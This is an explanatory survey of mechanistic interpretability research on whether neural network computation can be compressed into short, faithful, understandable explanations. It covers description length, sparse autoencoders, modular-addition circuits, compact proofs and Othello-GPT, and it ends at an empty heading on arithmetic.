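# Can the computation of trained neural networks be compressed into explanations that people can understand?

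## What it would mean to compress a trained network into an explanation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers, the weights, stay the same from one input to the next. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's outputs on a large body of examples become less wrong. The largest language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece, have trillions of weights.

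Anyone who has a trained network's weights can copy them, inspect each one and run the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is unusual for an empirical science. Observations are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can change any number during the computation to see what happens. Still, nobody can briefly explain how a large network does what it does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others or why it sometimes makes a mistake.

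Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs by studying their internals. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program file, and the numbers that appear while the network runs correspond to the contents of memory. Unlike most compiled programs, however, a network never had source code that people could read. It is unsettled whether researchers could write a substitute that is far shorter than the weights and still faithful to them. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly for this kind of full understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted substantially toward work with nearer uses in safety.

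### Weights, neurons and layers

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes while processing a particular input. A neuron is a unit that produces one such number. The simplest kind multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a running list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and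 Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the resulting sum into a probability for each possible next token.

Loss measures how wrong those predictions are. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits.

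Researchers test what depends on part of a network by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its activation with something uninformative. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that only a small share of the neurons matters much at any one moment. It does not show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the researchers chose which activations to switch off afresh each time the model ran.

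An ablation also does not show what the missing part was doing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured damage therefore combines the loss of the head's own contribution with the reaction of the rest of the network. They compare this to zebra finches, whose singing is disrupted at once when one song region of the brain is suddenly silenced, but recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

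### Counting bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed code. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. A third looks random but has four times as many 0s as 1s, so a good code can shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits, even though no rule determines any single digit.

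Most real data contain both regular patterns and randomness, and the two-part code handles both. It adds the length of a hypothesis, L(H), to the length of the data encoded using that hypothesis, L(D|H). The second term covers only what the hypothesis gets wrong or leaves uncertain. A more elaborate hypothesis makes L(H) larger and L(D|H) smaller, and the best hypothesis minimises the sum.

A table of the sums of all pairs of digits from 0 to 9 has 100 entries, each of which is one of the 19 numbers from 0 to 18. Each entry takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, bits to write down, so the whole table takes roughly 425 bits. The rule "add the two digits" replaces all of it. If somebody overwrites some of the entries with arbitrary numbers from the same range, the rule still helps, but each exception takes about 6.6 bits to locate and 4.25 bits to state, or about 11 bits in all. At about 39 exceptions,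 the corrections alone take 425 bits and the rule saves nothing. If writing down the rule itself takes 50 bits, it stops saving anything at about 34 exceptions.

These figures depend on the code. A more efficient code can specify the positions of all 39 exceptions at once, as one choice among all possible sets of 39. This takes about 93 bits, compared with 259 for locating them one at a time, and brings the rule with its exceptions to some 260 bits, well below 425. Grünwald treats this dependence as a serious difficulty for simple two-part codes, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. The problem matters little for long enough data if the code is a general-purpose programming language, since switching between such languages changes the shortest program's length by at most a fixed amount.

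*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to networks. The data are the network's behaviour, the hypothesis is an explanation of that behaviour, and the second term is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the network. An explanation, in this sense, is a description of how a network computes its outputs that a person can follow and that tests against the network could show to be wrong.

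The natural baseline for measuring compression is the list of weights, but its length isn't quite fixed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a two-part code for a network has to round the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the result. For example, a network with a billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. If it works equally well with 4 bits per weight, three quarters of those bits were unnecessary for its behaviour.

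### Short, faithful and understandable

Discussions of compression often fail to distinguish whether a network has a short description in bits, whether that description is faithful, and whether a person can understand it. A description can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

A zip file is shorter than the original but explains nothing, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark. Yang and colleagues study a more extreme case, the prequential code. A sender and a receiver share a set of photographs, an untrained network and the exact training procedure, but only the sender has the labels that say what each photograph shows. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block using a network trained on the previous blocks. The receiver can then repeat the full training and obtain the same weights without being sent them.

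A description that determines a network's weights can be much shorter than the weights themselves. The CIFAR-10 image collection has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and even a plain list of their labels takes only about 166,000 bits. A network with ten million weights at 16 bits each takes 160 million bits. Given the photographs and the training recipe, the labels determine the weights completely, but they don't explain how the network recognises a ship.

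This kind of compression is related to how well a network handles new data. Yang and colleagues define the regret as the number of bits the sender used to encode the labels minus the number needed to encode them with the finished network. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, given the shared procedure. In their experiments, the regret tracked the gap between performance on training data and on new data, with correlations of 0.9 or higher. These results give good reason to think that networks which generalise well can be compressed into fewer bits, but they don't guarantee that people can understand the compressed form.

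Faithfulness is how closely an explanation's predictions match what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a weak version, in which the outputs match, from a strong version called explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate steps match too. The difference matters because programs that work differently can have identical outputs. A program could produce all 100 entries in the table of sums by adding, by looking them up, or by applying a collection of narrow rules. One such rule, "If one digit is 0, give the other digit", covers 19 entries. Another, "If one digit is 9, write a 1 and then the other digit less one", covers 17 more.

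Gauderis and colleagues also rule out explanations that are true but useless, such as calling a component "a mathematical function". They require an explanation to contain enough detail to rebuild, within a set tolerance, what each explained component does. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls for coverage, meaning that an explanation should stay useful beyond the examples on which researchers found it. It also warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs.

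Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. They propose fixing a minimum level of faithfulness first and then looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it. Even then, a reader may understand each part of the explanation but not grasp the whole. A reader can understand every line of a telephone directory, for example, without being able to hold the directory in mind or shorten it much.

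### Neurons with several jobs, and dictionaries of features

If each neuron represented one recognisable thing, an explanation could start from a list of neurons. Early work on image networks found many neurons that seemed to do this and some that did not. The best-known exception responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

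The most influential explanation of such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Their activations form a plane, in which the three directions can be 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. When two concepts are present at that strength, each reads as only 0.5. When all three are, they cancel and the activations are zero. The scheme works if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere.

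The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which are an observation, from superposition, which is one explanation for them. Two concepts can lie at right angles to each other in a space of two neurons, with each at 45 degrees to both neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

This account is now disputed. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, withdraws his and Olah's earlier claim that a circuit in an image network was a case of superposition, and blames much of the apparent muddle on faults in older network designs and on weak tools. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but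 not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. On the other side, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on single neurons reflected the network's function less completely, and were harder for people to understand, than explanations based on the main directions in which its activations vary.

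Researchers who accepted superposition needed a way to recover the overlapping directions, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the standard one. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations at one place in the first network as a sum of a few items from a long list:

activation ≈ bias + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The bias is a fixed starting point. Each d is a direction, called a feature, which is meant to stand for one concept, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. The whole list of features is the dictionary. It usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. Training minimises

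squared error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where the squared error measures the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, and the second term, the sparsity penalty, charges for every feature in use. The strengths cannot be negative, and designers usually hold the directions to a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. The number λ sets the exchange rate. A high value gives short sums that look clean and miss more of the activation. Whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error.

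This objective doesn't guarantee that a feature matches a human concept. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, propose a label, and have to test it. A larger dictionary may reconstruct activations better but split one concept across several features. The objective also ignores the length of the dictionary, so *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes judging SAEs by description length instead.

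### Two expectations

One hypothesis is that a trained network's computation can be reduced to a modest set of mechanisms, each of which does the same work across many inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a version of this, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true. They also allow that parts of a network may have memorised answers or may use collections of faulty heuristics, which are narrow rules that give the right answer for only some inputs.

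Others expect a large network to consist mostly of such heuristics and stored facts. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued along these lines, reasoning that a network trained on complicated data must itself be complicated. Facts are the hardest part to compress, because no rule lets you work out the capital of one country from the capital of another.

If the first expectation is right, a description found on some inputs should keep working on others, and its length should level off as the range of inputs widens. Ablating one mechanism should damage a whole task, while replacing everything outside the description with typical values should leave the task largely intact. If the second is right, ablating one part should harm only a small set of inputs, and each further gain in faithfulness should need more new parts than the last. Average loss can hide this pattern, because an explanation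 can omit a fact that matters once in a million tokens with almost no effect on the average. Yet a network may hold a very large number of such facts, which together matter.

A short explanation that passes its tests shows that the network is compressible, at least for the inputs tested. Failing to find a short explanation is much weaker evidence that none exists, since, as Grünwald notes, no program can find the shortest description of every sequence. The case that a network relies on a sprawl of separate heuristics or facts is therefore strongest when researchers can identify them and show by ablation that the network uses them.

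## Tiny networks that add and compare numbers

The most favourable case for compression is a small network trained on a task with a short, exact rule. Researchers have studied addition modulo a prime number P more than any other such task. Adding modulo P means adding two whole numbers from 0 to P − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock.

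Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. The network has 512 neurons and, going by its dimensions, roughly 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon memorised the training pairs but still failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the unseen pairs right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. It could not have memorised the answers to pairs it had never seen, so it must have learned a rule for computing them.

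### Adding by rotation

The network first places each number on a circle. At a frequency k, the number a becomes the point at angle 360° × k × a / 113, which the network stores as the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Multiples of 113 add only full turns, which leave the point unchanged, so the point depends only on the sum's remainder after division by 113.

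The network obtains the combined angle by multiplying and adding cosines and sines. With w standing for 360° × k / 113, the identities are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons together compute these two quantities. The final step then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

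The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because the angle inside the cosine is then a whole number of turns.

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the number 100 lands at 140.2° (after twelve full turns) and 50 at 70.1° (after six). Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The first identity gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the second gives −0.504. Those are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is also the angle of 37 on this circle, so 37 scores 1.

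At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, the wrong answers 29 and 45 lie right beside 37 and score 0.998. The network therefore does the calculation at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. At frequency 35, the answer 45 lies almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

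This description is very short. Picking five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes about 22 bits. The recipe adds a few lines of code, and the strengths of the frequencies add five numbers, one for each. A table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits, and the weights take over 7 million at 32 bits each.

To test the account, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The account also implies that the output depends on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers deleted those directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

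The five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The remaining 5% seems to be residue rather than a second mechanism, since the network does slightly better without it, but a complete explanation would have to include it.

Training also affects how well a network can be compressed, because networks of the same size, trained on the same sums, can learn either a rule or a partial table of answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism grew gradually while performance on unseen pairs was still poor, and that this performance jumped only later, as the network shed its memorised answers. They attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, because rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never got past memorising.

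### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the Clock and showed that some networks use a different method. They worked with P = 59 and trained one network with its attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. This network also places numbers on circles, but then averages the two points.

On a clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 2. The average of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction. The average of 5 and 11, which also add up to 4 on a clock, lies in exactly the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read the sum from the line. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. The resulting score is

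|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes a single circle unreliable for numbers that are opposite or nearly opposite each other. On a clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. When P is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The network got 32.8% of sums right using only one circle, 91.4% using three, and 100% using all six.

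Both kinds of network solve the task perfectly and place numbers on circles, but their patterns of scores differ. On isolated circles of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. They built 600 networks that each use one of six known procedures to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. All had at least 96% accuracy, yet comparing their activations clearly separated the procedures that sort from those that count.

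Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as it increased, with wider networks switching later. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in a circle. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not explain. These percentages don't show how common circular arrangements are in ordinary training, because they come from a strict test of circularity and a deliberately wide range of attention strengths. But they do show that Clock and Pizza cover only part of what networks learn, even on this task.

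*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later gave a simpler description, treating Clock and Pizza as two versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders under several smaller divisors. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Each circle gives approximate information of this kind, and together the circles single out the answer. This description covers more networks because it leaves out how each one combines its inputs. The two algorithms still differ there, since the Clock needs products of the two inputs' coordinates, while the Pizza's first step only adds them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) states this difference formally.

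*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the rotation idea to other mathematical groups, such as rearrangements of a set of objects, with matrices in place of rotations. Multiplication modulo a prime took longer to explain, because the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which could have suggested that no short explanation existed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that dense pattern to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, the pattern became sparse and the network turned out to be adding the exponents.

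### Turning an explanation into a proof

Counting the bits in a recipe doesn't account for the parts of the network that the recipe leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. The amount of computation in the proof measures the length of the explanation. The gap between the accuracy the proof guarantees and the network's real accuracy roughly indicates how faithful the explanation is.

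In one experiment, 151 networks, each trained from a different random start, learned to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each network has one attention head, no MLP neurons and about 8,300 weights. A one-sentence explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so 21 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as 16.

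The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works. A much shorter proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the fact that the network's computation splits into a few separate paths. They proved that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers, so at most about a million cases need checking. The sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over triples of numbers. They use the explanation to treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group, and assume the worst case for that group.

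| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced mainly to "larger numbers get more" | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 31.6% |

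These are averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to powers of two. The last two proofs save little computation at this size, but their operation counts would grow more slowly in larger networks.

Going from brute force to the cubic proof reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy doesn't change. A guarantee of 70% means that the shorter proof cannot rule out failure on the remaining inputs, not that the explanation is 30% wrong. Gross and colleagues compare a proof to a pessimistic form of ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the network to the most damaging values possible.

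The results also depend on the skill of the person writing the proof. One technique in the sub-cubic proof separates a quantity's average from its variation, which avoids assuming two incompatible worst cases at once. Without it, the guarantee falls from 70% to 35% for the same amount of computation. The measured length is therefore an upper limit on how long an explanation needs to be, and a more skilled person might find a shorter one.

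### Why small errors spoil short proofs

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices, or grids of weights. Nearly all of the product is a single pattern that gives larger numbers more attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest of the product matters little. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, it changes the comparison between two numbers by less than 1.85, while each step up in the size of a number adds about 7 on the same scale.

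Finding the figure of 1.85, however, requires multiplying out the matrices, the work that a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Using only the largest factor by which the finished product can stretch an input gives a limit of 10.7. Multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each of the four leftover matrices gives 43. A calculation that takes even less computing, based on the sum of the squared entries in each matrix, gives 2,732. The main pattern spans only about 440 between the numbers 0 and 63, so noise as large as the last limit allows could hide it completely.

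The real error is the same in every case. The limits grow because each one allows for the possibility that what one matrix amplifies most is also what the next matrix amplifies most. In the trained network, the leftover matrices look like random noise and such alignments mostly don't occur, but that depends on thousands of individual entries. Gross and colleagues found a better shortcut that lowered the limit to 5.67, but they had no equally good way to avoid the matrix multiplication altogether. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

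This is a stronger argument against short proofs than against short explanations. If we assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel, the one-sentence account should predict nearly perfect accuracy. The assumption could still fail on rare inputs, which are the ones a guarantee is meant to cover. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has since pursued this approach.

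### Opening the block of neurons

The networks that add have MLP neurons, unlike the ones that find the largest number. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of this block of neurons, but didn't explain how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. They checked that step by running every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for the Pizza network.

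The averaged point in a Pizza network lies at half the required angle, so the neurons have to double it. Each neuron has a preferred angle, φ, and responds more strongly the closer the point lies to that direction. Its outgoing weights then add a wave to the scores, shifted by 2φ. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With k now standing for the frequency in radians, the exact area is

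∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over one full turn, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the Pizza's distance factor. Hundreds of neurons reduce to one formula and a statement about how their angles are spread. Under this account, adding neurons makes the rectangles thinner without lengthening the explanation.

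Yip and colleagues measured an error of 3% to 5% in the rectangle approximation by running all the inputs. They also proved an upper limit of 48% to 70% from the weights alone, in time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible inputs a or b. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the network, but these limits are more than ten times the real error. They are loose for a similar reason to the limits in the earlier proofs. Gaps between rectangles partly cancel against overlaps, and nobody knew how to calculate the cancellation with little computation. In 100 of 151 networks with different random starts, every relevant neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

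The closer analysis also changed the accepted account. Across all the output scores, the Clock formula fitted the supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually double the first. This second frequency strengthens the right answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, where the Pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with doubled spacing, but judged that they contributed little to the final predictions. They got their 99% fit by studying circles in isolation, which would hide the contribution of the others.

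### A network of 432 weights

In 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks that are far smaller yet harder to explain. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks with sequences of numbers. One family finds the position of the second-largest number. These networks are recurrent, which means they read a sequence one number at a time and update a small set of neurons at each step.

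ARC thinks an explanation should let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights instead of measuring it on examples, which requires more than a plausible algorithm. ARC measures the explanation's length in bits of surprise, counting every unlikely-looking fact about the weights that the explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the accuracy afterwards. It considers the network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

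The smallest of the three networks ARC discusses has ten weights and handles sequences of two numbers. Its explanation takes about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, and comparing pairs of coefficients in four regions takes 4 more. The other 22 are for two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in about 2,000. ARC used these facts to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. A network with 32 weights, for sequences of three numbers, is 98.5% accurate, and ARC considers it more or less understood. Checking cases one by one would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon be longer than the weights.

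The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the sequence 3, 1, 5, for example, the first holds 3 and the second holds 2. The other three combine such values into comparisons with the latest number, and two of them leave out one earlier position when taking the maximum.

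Maximums that leave out one position are useful for this task, because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built design. The analysis also did not track its approximation errors, which grow as it moves on to more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has no way to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights that is as precise as random sampling for the same amount of computing. It has set finding one as an open challenge, and says that success on most of its larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

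The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain, since a network with 227,000 weights has a short and largely accurate explanation. That explanation is probably short partly because modular addition treats every number alike, so hundreds of neurons can perform the same operation at different angles. The AlgZoo network has fewer neurons than the hand-built solution and may have to use each one for several purposes. ARC's standard is also harder to meet because it requires explaining the network's failures as well as its successes. The leave-one-out method can reach 99% accuracy, so it doesn't explain why the trained network gets nearly one sequence in twenty wrong.

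## Othello and arithmetic: one algorithm or many rules of thumb

Networks that learn from game records or ordinary text can also behave as if they followed exact rules that nobody gave them. Researchers have studied this closely in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and in language models that do arithmetic. They found readable intermediate steps and many narrow rules in both cases, but disagree about whether those rules amount to an algorithm.

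### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

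In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights, to continue such lists. The model has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and starts with no information about which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training, and 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

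To test whether the network represented the board, they then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its computation. The predicted moves now fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach.

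*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the board has a simpler form when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. A linear probe with these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with at most about 75% for black and white. Adding one fixed direction to the residual stream was enough to flip a disc, and the resulting move predictions were as accurate as with the earlier, more complicated method. The probe for the whole board has 64 squares × 3 labels × 512 numbers, or about 98,000 numbers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board layouts in seven language models of different designs trained on the game.

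An internal board would let us explain separately how the moves determine the board and how the board determines the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a shortcut may work late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Yet altering the internal board still changes the predictions in these positions, so they suspect that several circuits work in parallel.

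### How Othello-GPT computes the board

A person following a game would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot do this for a game of 60 moves. Each update would depend on the one before and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, would need its own layer. The model instead has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps.

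In 2024, researchers who analysed the network's components concluded that it probably does so with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, which they called a bag of heuristics. For example, one neuron in the second layer implements roughly this rule: if the opponent has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, since a disc on A4 can trap discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule ignores who held B4 and C4 before the move, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the result. It also doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. Across many games, the probe's reading of a square rose and fell through the early layers before settling, as one would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

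The researchers had more systematic evidence about legal moves. A move is legal if some line from the empty square crosses one or more opposing discs and ends at one of the player's own. On an eight-by-eight board there are 1,036 such patterns. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. The F1 score combines how many cases a detector catches with how often it is right when it fires. Neurons in just three layers covered 75.2% of the patterns at that threshold, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

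Ablating one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, ablating similar neurons raised the probability by 15%, so these neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suspect this helps the network give all legal moves equal probability, which is the best prediction when the training games are random. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because some squares, such as the corners, are rarely playable early in a game.

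The many-rules view predicts this result, because removing one part should affect only a small set of cases. However, the researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules. A list of local checks is also weak evidence against an algorithm, because an ordinary program that loops over the squares of a board performs the same kind of checks when it runs. If a parallel machine did them all at once, the loop would no longer be visible.

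A long list has a short description if something short can generate it. For legal moves, the single sentence that defines a pattern generates all 1,036 patterns, 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. It is less clear whether the rules that compute the board have a short description. The researchers traced the A4 rule in detail, but a short description is possible only if the same kind of rule recurs, suitably shifted, across the board. If the rules differ irregularly from square to square, the description has to list them one by one.

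### Arithmetic as thousands of narrow rules

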